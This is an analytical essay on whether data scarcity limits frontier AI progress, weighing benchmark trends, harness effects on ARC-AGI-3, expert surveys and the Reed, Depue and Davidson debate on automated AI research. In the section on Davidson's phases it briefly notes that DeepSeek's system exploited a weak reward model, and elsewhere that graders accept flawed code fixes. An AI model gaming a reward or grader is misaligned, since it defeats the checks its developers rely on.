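Experiments on small models can separate the effect of data from the effects of compute and training method, but they can't show whether a shortage of data has held back the largest systems. The record of those systems can at least rule out some possibilities. Epoch AI's main projection was that developers would use up the public text between 2026 and 2032. If the supply of text limits capability, progress should level off as developers get close to using it up. Scores should stay low on reasoning problems unlike those in the training data if logical reasoning is the limit.

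### The overall trend

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The table lists some of the models that set records.

| Model | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
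| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Reported November 2026 | 174 |

According to Epoch AI, the record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that month, so a rise of 14 points a year would bring the record to about 167 by November 2026. Fable 5.2 scored seven points above that. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) also say its score was higher than the earlier trend would have predicted.

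The last row may not be strictly comparable with the others because Epoch AI has changed its statistical method (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). But Gemini 3 Pro's score differs by only about one point between two of Epoch AI's tables, and an error of that size would not hide a slowdown.

The record rose most slowly in 2023, by 0.3 points in almost a year, and nobody expected text to run out that early. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that growth became 90% faster in April 2024, and noted that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. But the best score among models without reasoning training also rose quickly, from 127.6 in April 2024 to 137.6 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year. Reasoning training therefore can't explain the whole acceleration, although the last of those models, GPT-4.5, was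 also unusually large.

The index can rise steadily even if each year's gain takes more resources than the last. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If leading developers' compute grew at a similar rate, each year's 14-point gain took far more compute than the previous year's. The record is therefore evidence against the idea that the supply of text puts a ceiling on progress, but it doesn't show that the supply of text isn't slowing progress.

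### Pretraining and what comes after it

Gains from later stages of training could also hide a slowdown in pretraining. In late 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its successive models, giving outsiders a rare chance to see pretraining progress separately. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Over the same period, OpenAI's standard models rose from 126 to 153 on Epoch AI's index. Zvi attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, to later training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the loss had fallen a great deal by GPT-6.2.

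These figures may be unreliable. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts it, but OpenAI admits it measured the loss on only a small amount of text.

If the plateau is real, the cause could be a shortage of text, or a decision to keep models small enough to run cheaply and use the extra compute for reinforcement learning. The chart is consistent with both explanations. In either case, OpenAI found a way to improve pretraining in 2026, and its models kept improving during three years of nearly flat loss. That is less surprising because better reasoning changes the average loss very little.

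The index also allows a nearly controlled comparison of models with and without reasoning training. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a base model and came out less than a month apart. V3 scored 133.1, and R1, which was trained to reason, scored 139.7. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B. The one trained to reason at length scored 144.8, and the other scored 139.0. Reasoning training therefore added about six points in each case, or roughly five months of progress at the recent rate.

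DeepSeek-V4-Pro is larger than DeepSeek-V3.2 and was trained on about twice as much text, but it scored only 2.8 points higher on an index of benchmark results. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap slightly, and many of the benchmarks in such indices test mathematics and code, where reasoning training helps most. Even so, the comparison suggests that extra pretraining text was not the fastest way to raise the score.

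### Puzzles with few examples

An index of many benchmarks measures knowledge and reasoning together. The ARC-AGI tests, which the ARC Prize foundation runs, are designed to isolate the ability to work out an unfamiliar rule. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, one before and one after a change. For example, a blue square might move down until it touches a grey bar in one pair, and a green triangle might do the same in another. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

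Each puzzle deliberately comes with only three or four examples. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A system given ten thousand examples per puzzle could do well by using large amounts of data well, but with so few it has to learn quickly. Remembering the answers to other puzzles doesn't help much, because each puzzle has its own rule. A low score could therefore mean poor logic or poor sample efficiency, and the test was not built to distinguish the two.

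By December 2025, the best scores on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, were around 50%. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) lists 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, 45.1% for Gemini 3 Deep Think and 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. The developers reported these scores themselves, and Buntz warns that they still needed independent checking.

In 2026, ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with short turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of results from September 2026 for the same model on unpublished games. Each set used a different harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what the model can carry from one turn to the next. The Standard harness,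 which is the same for every company's models, lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
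| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Only the Standard results are comparable between companies. On that harness, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the rise from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% is still very large for two models released about two months apart.

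Both harnesses used the same parameters, so neither training data nor any fixed inability to reason can explain the difference between the columns. The harnesses differed in how much of its earlier work the model could use. OpenAI had seen the same effect with Sol, as it describes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The makers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, claim 99.95% for Opus 5 with their own harness, though nobody appears to have verified this. These results fit the theorems about chains of thought, and low scores on the Standard harness may partly reflect the model's limited access to its earlier work.

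ARC Prize also compared how many actions Astra and about 500 members of the public needed. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. In ARC Prize's recordings, Astra condensed each game into a shorthand of objects and rules, with plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".

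In a new game, Astra needed less experience than a typical person. Patel argues that models learn far less efficiently than people, and one reply is that the fairest comparison is with a model that has finished pretraining. Astra's result supports that reply, at least for games of this kind. The result doesn't make the original training more efficient, and OpenAI may have trained Astra on other games that resemble these. ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and notes that the games are closed-ended and always respond the same way to the same action.

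Other games have given mixed results. In July 2026, before Astra came out, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, which suggested that models struggle to improve through repeated attempts. By October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the best models were winning over 90% of games of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, at its basic difficulty, after struggling to win at all six months earlier.

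### Research-level mathematics

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% in early 2026, but that GPT-5.5 reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 88% by June. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to OpenAI figures reproduced by Vellum, which sells tools for building AI applications.

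In the meantime, Epoch AI audited the test and corrected errors in 42% of the problems across all four tiers, which raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The corrections can account for only a small part of the rise. If 42% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty and every correct answer to them had been marked wrong, a score of 5% on the whole set would mean about 9% on the sound problems.

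Models have also begun to solve open mathematical problems, whose answers can't have been in the training text. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which states that if no single link holds a network together, some collection of loops will cover every link exactly twice. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI model and Claude Mythos have each solved a longstanding problem posed by Paul Erdős. A new proof needs more checking than a numerical answer, and developers' announcements are weaker evidence than acceptance by mathematicians. But if even some of these proofs are right, it is hard to argue that the models can only repeat arguments they have read, though the methods they combined may well have been in their training data.

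### Whole pieces of work

Performance is much weaker on complete jobs. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems entire freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Fable 5 achieved the 16.1%, just after scoring 88% on FrontierMath's hardest problems. Epoch AI ran a smaller test of this kind on its own work. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and Mantell and Stewart sum up the result as "not yet".

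OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete real research tasks inside the company without help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam takes OpenAI's data as evidence that benchmarks badly overstate progress. Between June and October, the length of task that agents at OpenAI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than one would expect from extrapolating the benchmark results of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to mark them, while real work is messier.

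The table is more favourable. In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they did in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time had therefore more than doubled in seven months. METR's 2025 chart showed task lengths doubling every seven months, so at this low success rate, progress on real work has at least matched the older trend. Naam compares it with forecasts of faster growth and a much higher success rate.

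Both findings could be correct. Agents may be getting better at occasionally finishing long tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones, for example because those tasks depend on something nobody wrote down. OpenAI's researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would make progress look slower than it was.

Developers' own figures for office work show a similar gap between doing well and doing well every time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes a task. In a test on real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five of its attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard, that would mean 91% accuracy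 on a single attempt. A model that accurate would be useful, but somebody would still have to check its work.

### Why some fields are ahead

The table compares the best scores on five tests in the second half of 2026. The middle three come from the Hindustan Times article on Fable 5.2, *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. These results suggest that models do best where they have many digital examples to learn from and automatic checks to practise against.

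| Test | Kind of work | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research tasks | 74.6% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Programming | 69.9% |
| AutomationBench | Business procedures | 53.9% |
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects | 16.1% |

The order is roughly what a shortage of data and checks would produce. A program can instantly mark a mathematical answer, but no simple program can judge an architect's drawings. However, the designers of each test chose its difficulty, so 70% in programming and 54% in business procedures are not directly comparable. Freelance projects also take longer than most test questions and require many skills at once, so they might be harder even for a model that had practiced them as much as mathematics.

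Agents succeeded at 79% of OpenAI's research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. If only examples and automatic checks mattered, agents should have done best at writing code, because the web is full of code and programs can test it. The simplest explanation for why they did worst is that the coding tasks were harder. Another is that the training data included too little relevant code, since the code that runs the largest models is mostly private. OpenAI's breakdown doesn't separate these explanations, because the three kinds of task may also differ in length.

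Robotics is a partial exception to the pattern. Recordings of robots are scarce compared with text, and Patel says that even millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for complex, open-ended tasks. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. According to the Hindustan Times, the model also improved on tasks Anthropic had never explicitly trained it to do. Skills learned elsewhere may make up for some of the missing examples. But a simulator can check each attempt automatically, so simulated robotics lacks only one of the two advantages of mathematics.

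Naam's point about benchmarks also complicates the comparison. Researchers mostly build tests that a program can mark, and developers can turn the same kinds of tasks into training. In fields without automatic checks, models have less material to practise on, and there are fewer measurements, so progress is harder to see. A better study would choose tasks that take skilled people equally long, then compare success rates by how many public examples exist and whether a program can check the result. OpenAI already estimates how long its internal tasks would take a person, so it has much of what such a study would need.

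### Better data or better algorithms

The record of where models improved doesn't show how much of the improvement came from data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that most of it did. He doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and thinks that developers have mainly widened and improved what models train on. He counts reinforcement learning as part of this, since it uses compute and an automatic check to find good examples. Developers also pay experts for demonstrations, including specialists who convert old documents into polished Word files. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

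Patel's main evidence is how quickly rivals catch up. He cites an Epoch AI finding that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. The index shows a similar gap. Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, scored 157.3, a level that GPT-5.4 Pro had passed in March. Patel reasons that competitors can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers, but can't use those answers to copy its training settings or design details. He argues that catching up would take longer if such details drove progress.

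Methods also spread quickly, however. DeepSeek published the recipe for R1, and other developers describe their designs in technical reports. A rival that trains on a leading model's answers also benefits from the algorithms that produced the model, without knowing what they were. Rapid copying therefore shows that what leaders achieve is easy to pass on, but it is much weaker evidence of how they achieved it. Mantell and Stewart find a wider gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months, which neither explanation obviously predicts.

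Freethink makes a similar case over a longer period. After AlexNet, transformers let models learn from the text of the web, training on people's preferences let them learn from human judgements of good writing, and reasoning models could learn from automatic checkers such as calculators and compilers. The essay argues that the new data must have made the difference, because the underlying methods had mostly existed since the 1990s or earlier. It also mentions researchers who spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, which ended up performing about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. It infers from this that a data set limits how much any method can learn, and it expects the next breakthrough to come from video or robots.

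The history can also be read as showing that methods were the limit. Compilers had existed for decades before anyone used them to train reasoning models at scale, and the web was large before transformers could make full use of it. In each case, developers had the material but lacked a workable method. A tie between two good designs does not show that data is the limit either. Kim and colleagues got much more out of the same text with stronger regularisation and ensembles. A data set may well have an upper limit, but ordinary training was far from it.

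The comparisons between DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and between the two versions of Qwen3-235B, are hard to interpret for the same reason. Reasoning training added about six points while the pretraining text stayed fixed. Patel would attribute those points to data, since the model learned from its own successful attempts. Someone who thinks in terms of algorithms would credit the method that produced and rewarded those attempts. The gain is real either way, and the disagreement is partly over what counts as data.

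The larger problem is that between GPT-4 and Fable 5.2, leading developers used more compute, bought more expert work, built more practice tasks and changed their training methods all at once, and mostly kept the details secret. A gain in the index could have come from any one of these changes, or from a combination in which none would have worked alone. To separate their effects, a developer would have to train a current model on 2023 data, or a 2023 model on current data, with the same amount of compute. No leading laboratory has published such an experiment at full scale.

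METR, which has seen more than most outsiders, published an assessment in November 2026 of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Globaia reports that METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work and it may have missed some. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

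## What experts and forecasters judge

Laboratories keep most of the direct evidence private, so the opinions of people in the field matter more than they otherwise would. Opinions are weaker evidence than experiments, but some rest on arguments readers can check, and a few are forecasts old enough to compare with what happened.

### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers periodically since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents who had recently published at six leading venues. One question was about what had driven progress. Respondents estimated how much slower AI progress would have been if only half as much of an input had been available over the past decade. The five inputs were researchers' effort, the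 falling cost of computing, effort to make training data sets larger and more available, funding, and progress in algorithms.

Respondents estimated that progress would have slowed the most if computing costs had fallen half as much, and the least if researchers' effort or algorithmic progress had been halved. Data sets and funding came in between. Respondents thought all five inputs had mattered a good deal, and Grace and colleagues point out that such similar estimates don't fit the common story that cheap computing is the dominant driver. But more people than expected answered exactly 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

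The question is easy to misunderstand, so two people who agree about how AI works could give quite different answers. Suppose the price of computing fell by 90% over the decade, so that a dollar bought ten times as much. Half of that fall could mean a 45% drop in price, so that a dollar bought 1.8 times as much computing. It could also mean half as many doublings of the computing a dollar buys, which would make the increase 3.2 times.

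Even perfect answers wouldn't show which input limits progress now, because the question is about how much each input contributed in the past rather than what more of it would add today. A bakery would have sold far less bread over the past ten years with half the flour, but more flour won't help now if its storeroom is full and it has only one small oven. The question also covers a decade that ended before the first reasoning models, and the list of inputs leaves out logical reasoning because it isn't one.

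In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's 2025 report on the future of AI research, most respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. It found that 52.4% thought artificial general intelligence would require a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be.

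However, about 66% of the Cybernews respondents said that artificial general intelligence already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 19 of the 103 must therefore have said this and also that a breakthrough was needed, so people who see a need for a breakthrough don't always expect a long wait. The answers don't show whether the breakthrough would be a method that learns from less data, one that reasons more reliably, or something else.

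Researchers have come to expect advanced AI sooner, even as worries about data have grown. AI Impacts asks them when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2022 survey, respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2060. That year moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and to 2042 in the next one, presented in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. That survey took place in December 2024, the same month that Sutskever spoke of "peak data" at NeurIPS, one of the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

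These dates depend heavily on wording. When the 2024 survey asked about the automation of every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In 2023, people asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while people asked for probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The 2024 survey also had a response rate of only 10%. It probably under-represented staff of the leading companies, who have the best view of the constraints, because those companies now publish less at the conferences.

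### Practice that nobody has recorded

The fullest arguments about data come from a 2026 dispute over what would happen if AI systems could do AI research. Many people in the industry expect that each generation of AI systems would then build a better one, soon producing systems far better than people at almost everything. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may automate AI research but argues that general superintelligence would not quickly follow.

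Reed observes that models are good at what they have practised. Mechanize, which builds training environments, describes its work as one engineer spending a week on a task that fixes a single failure seen in a leading model. Reed argues that if practising one skill easily improved others, developers would have shown this by now and wouldn't need to fix failures one at a time.

Reed says the material for practice does not exist for most work. Computer code is unusual because the text on the web is the work itself. For negotiating or running a company, the web has descriptions and advice but no record of the steps. Reed compares training on such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He guesses that without the internet, getting AI programming to its present level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Even ten billion hours would cost $300 billion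 at $30 an hour.

That thought experiment probably overstates how much data a model needs to learn a new field today. A model that learns accounting, for example, can already read, calculate and write programs. But Reed's main point would hold even if a model needed a thousand times less data, because it still couldn't learn from records that nobody made.

Reed gives two reasons to doubt that simulation can make up for a lack of real-world data. First, a system can't tell whether it is improving at a task if its only measure is a test it wrote itself. He cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software. The title of his essay refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Second, some information doesn't exist until people act.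 For example, nobody can look up how many customers will return to a restaurant that hasn't opened, and a simulator would have to invent their tastes.

The second reason applies more to markets, politics and war than to work with settled standards, such as tax returns, where correctness doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Reed also makes an exception for programming and some communications and legal work, in which AI companies are their own customers. His argument therefore counts more against AI skill spreading rapidly through the economy than against rapid progress in AI research. But he also applies it to research. He told Transformer that AI research includes skills such as research taste, running huge computing clusters and producing chips, and that much of the relevant knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has run.

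In *A Stargate for Data*, published two months after Reed's essay, Depue agrees that coverage is the constraint but is far more hopeful about current methods. He thinks pretraining and reinforcement learning are enough for most economically valuable work, given minor improvements and more compute. He writes that leading models would "surely" be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at programming if they had as much data in those fields. On this view, poor reasoning is hardly a separate limit, and the speed of automation depends on how fast developers can collect records of each job.

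No developer has published an experiment that tests Depue's view by giving one profession the same coverage as programming and measuring whether performance catches up. The 2026 ranking of fields, with mathematics far ahead of freelance projects, fits that view. The poor results of OpenAI's agents on its internal coding tasks are a slight reason to doubt it.

Depue applies the same argument to the market for data. He expects each additional data set to become more valuable as models improve, because a system that does 99% of a job still needs a person, and the data for the last 1% removes that need. Many investors assume instead that demand for human-made data will disappear. He sums up the investment as "AGI long, ASI short", meaning that data companies would prosper on the way to general intelligence, and by the time laboratories no longer needed them, superintelligence would have disrupted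 every other business too. He mentions a rumour that Mercor, a three-year-old company that hires experts to produce training data, has $2 billion in revenue. If that is right, Mercor has more than a quarter of the whole market, which he estimates at $7 billion.

Rising sales are good evidence that laboratories find the data worth buying, but weaker evidence that data is the binding constraint.

### Davidson's three phases

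In the September 2026 essay from Forethought, Tom Davidson argues that these limits will slow progress but not stop it. He divides the future into three phases. In the first, developers continue to scale up until a company would make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. In the second, AI improves its own software inside a data centre, with little growth in compute. In the third, AI learns the thousands of jobs in the wider economy.

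Davidson thinks that, in the first phase, limited data quantity and quality already reduce the gains from pretraining, and that poor coverage of research skills might significantly delay the automation of AI research. If skills practiced on some tasks transfer poorly to others, developers may have to build tasks for most parts of a researcher's work. Davidson, Reed and Depue therefore disagree much less about the next few years than their conclusions suggest.

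Davidson does not think the second phase requires ever more data. Forecasts of this phase extrapolate past improvements in software, and better software achieves the same ability with less compute and less data. Researchers can also reuse data in every experiment. But he acknowledges that much of the measured improvement may have come from better data rather than better algorithms. Reed cites two other analysts who reach that conclusion, and Patel argues much the same. If they are right, the forecasts assume that data will keep improving at the past rate.

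He doubts that it will, because of what he calls the human-quality ceiling. So far, developers have improved data by filtering out bad text and paying experts to demonstrate what they know, but neither method produces anything better than the best human work. To get past that level, AI would have to make its own examples, perhaps by thinking for a long time about each one and training the next model to reach the same result quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives the scarcity of data at the top of the human range as one reason that AI might arrive later than the author expects.

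Davidson replies that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, so reinforcement learning can already go beyond the human level. Recent proofs of open conjectures in mathematics support him, if they hold up. But mathematics is the most favourable case, because a program can check a formal proof however clever it is. Where people judge the answers, their judgement limits the training signal, and DeepSeek's trouble with reward models shows how readily a system can exploit a weak judge.

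The other obstacle in the second phase is a lack of writing about new inventions. Today's models learned how the transformer works from millions of human-written tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. If an AI system invents a replacement, none of that material will exist for it. Adding a few technical papers to the training data wouldn't be enough, because models need many varied examples to learn. AI systems might therefore match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind them on techniques that AI systems invented. AI systems could write the tutorials themselves, but this would take compute, and Davidson notes that models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text.

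He argues that these handicaps would slow AI's progress but not stop it from accelerating, because they make each step harder by about the same amount. Suppose that without any handicap the first step takes a year and each later step takes 25% less time than the one before. The table compares a handicap that lengthens every step by half with one that multiplies by 1.5 at each step.

| Step | No handicap | Constant handicap | Growing handicap |
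|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 months | 18.0 months | 18.0 months |
| 2 | 9.0 months | 13.5 months | 20.3 months |
| 3 | 6.8 months | 10.1 months | 22.8 months |
| 4 | 5.1 months | 7.6 months | 25.6 months |

As Davidson says, progress still accelerates if the handicap is constant. A growing handicap slows progress, and in this example acceleration ends once the handicap grows by more than a third at each step, so his conclusion depends on it staying roughly constant. The handicap might shrink, because better learning methods would need fewer tutorials. It might also grow, because each new technique takes AI further from anything people have written about and AI's work becomes harder to check. Davidson would be surprised if the shortages more than doubled the length of this phase, but he has no measurement of how the handicap changes.

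He also notes that some algorithms help only in models trained with more compute and more data. If software improves half as fast when training compute stays fixed, he thinks this could very plausibly block the self-accelerating phase. He classes this obstacle as a shortage of compute, which is fair because compute stays nearly fixed in his scenario.

### Recording people at work

For the third phase, Davidson estimates how quickly developers could collect the missing records of real jobs. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have 300 years of experience in four months, since 1,000 people working for a third of a year add up to 333 years.

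Such a collection would capture rare events well. Something that happens to a worker once in ten years would turn up about 33 times. But no single recording lasts more than four months, so slow events would be captured poorly. An accountant's recording might miss the year-end accounts, and an engineer's wouldn't show whether a bridge needed repairs a decade later. The recordings also show only what people did, whereas a model that practises a task learns what happens when it tries something else.

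The recordings for one job would amount to about 75 billion tokens if everyone worked full time, at the 30 tokens a second that Epoch AI uses for video. That is within Patel's range for everything a person sees, hears and reads by adulthood, so it could be plenty for a learner as efficient as a person. But it's only about 0.2% as many tokens as were used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The estimate therefore works only if the second phase has already produced a much better way of learning, as Davidson assumes.

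Reed expects collecting the data itself to take longer. In his example for Transformer, every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wears a camera, narrates their work and answers the AI's questions. He thinks developers would need months of such data to begin, that their first attempt would fail, and that learning to use this new kind of data would take more time. Many such small delays could add several years. Davidson's four months covers one successful round of recording, and neither has evidence on how many rounds would be needed.

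Companies may also refuse to take part because they fear training their competitors. Davidson admits that most companies would refuse today, but he expects AI companies to offer owners more than they could ever make from their records, or to train a model that only the owner may use. Once one firm in an industry accepted, its rivals would find it hard to refuse, and he guesses that AI would automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the second phase. A reader of Depue's essay says that many publishers who sold their text to OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 now regret it. If so, owners may demand better terms next time.

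### Choosing a learning method without real problems

Davidson's second phase has to produce a method that learns new jobs as efficiently as people do. Reed doubts that researchers, human or AI, could recognise such a method while working only inside a data centre. They need problems on which to compare methods, and if they have only programming, mathematics and invented exercises, they may choose the method that is best at those. He points out that evolution shaped human learning on a wide range of real problems.

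In reply, Davidson distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, mastered both games with the same method. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robots. The human brain evolved for life on the savannah, but people now use it for string theory. Developers could do better than evolution by testing methods on tasks unlike those used to develop them, such as using unfamiliar accounting software or playing a complicated online game, and keeping only the methods that still work.

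The examples are good evidence that a learning method can apply to a wider range of problems than the skills it produces, but they don't show that it can do so without new data. AlphaZero had the exact rules of each game and could play as many games as it needed, and the transformer needed large collections of images to learn to recognise them. The examples are also successes picked in hindsight, and researchers learned that the methods transferred by trying them on the new problems, as Reed says they must. But trying out a method takes far less data than training a model for every job. Davidson assumes that developers would have some real tasks to test methods on, and even a few might be enough to reject a method that works only in simulation.

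Researchers could test the disagreement now by ranking several learning methods on programming and mathematics alone, then giving each the same small amount of data from office work, laboratory work and robotics. If the ranking stayed the same, Reed's objection would be much weaker. If it changed, developers would have reason to doubt any method they had chosen using only digital tasks.

Games offer some evidence, but it can support either side. Reed gave the example of the card game Dominion, which Claude could write convincing advice about but wasn't very good at playing. By October, the best models were winning most of their games of Slay the Spire, which also involves building a deck of cards. This shows that such a weakness can disappear quickly. But a computer can run a card game millions of times, so Reed would expect practice to solve this sort of problem.

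### How earlier forecasts turned out

Scoring a forecast of slowing progress requires a definition of slowing. Gwern, in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, points out that returns to scale have always diminished, and proposes that "diminishing returns" should mean doing worse than the known scaling laws predict. The closest public example is OpenAI's pretraining loss, which was nearly flat from 2023 to late 2025. But outsiders don't know how much compute and text went into those models, so they can't work out what loss the laws would have predicted. Most forecasters, however, were predicting what AI could do, which is easier to check.

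In 2023, Chau wrote that progress was slowing or about to slow, and that economic forecasts should assume capabilities "relatively close" to those of the time. He was wrong about capabilities. The record on Epoch AI's index hardly moved for almost a year, but it then rose steeply, and models went from school arithmetic to research mathematics. His longer-range forecasts, for the ten years after 2023 and for 2043, cannot be judged yet. He correctly predicted that hardware costs would become a serious constraint, but investors were willing to pay far more than he seems to have expected.

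In *Why LLM Advancements Have Slowed* (December 2024), Drew Breunig wrote that gains would now be "slow, incremental, and hard-fought" because developers had used up the material the internet had built up over decades. The index rose by about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, released that month, and by about 16 points a year from then until November 2026. On this measure, gains were neither slow nor incremental, though they may well have been hard-fought, given how much more developers spent.

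Sutskever's remark about peak data, from the same month, is harder to call wrong. He was talking about pretraining, and his premise about compute and the internet remains true. The flat loss at OpenAI is at least consistent with trouble in pretraining. But pretraining has not ended. DeepSeek doubled its training text between V3 and V4, and OpenAI's loss improved again in 2026. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, Sutskever emphasised the learning method more. He said the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research, and that models generalise dramatically worse than people. In his view, the supply of text matters because models learn so little from it.

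Forecasts about reasoning may also have been too cautious. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving long-standing open problems, such as those with a Millennium Prize, within 27 years. Three years later, OpenAI claimed a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture isn't a Millennium problem, and mathematicians still have to confirm the proof. If they do, the forecasts for mathematical reasoning were about two decades too late. Respondents were more optimistic about learning from little data, giving better than even odds that within ten years AI would beat novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of play.

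More recent forecasts may have the same bias. In spring 2026, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. At that pace it would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert didn't give eight hours an even chance until 2030. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, said 2028.

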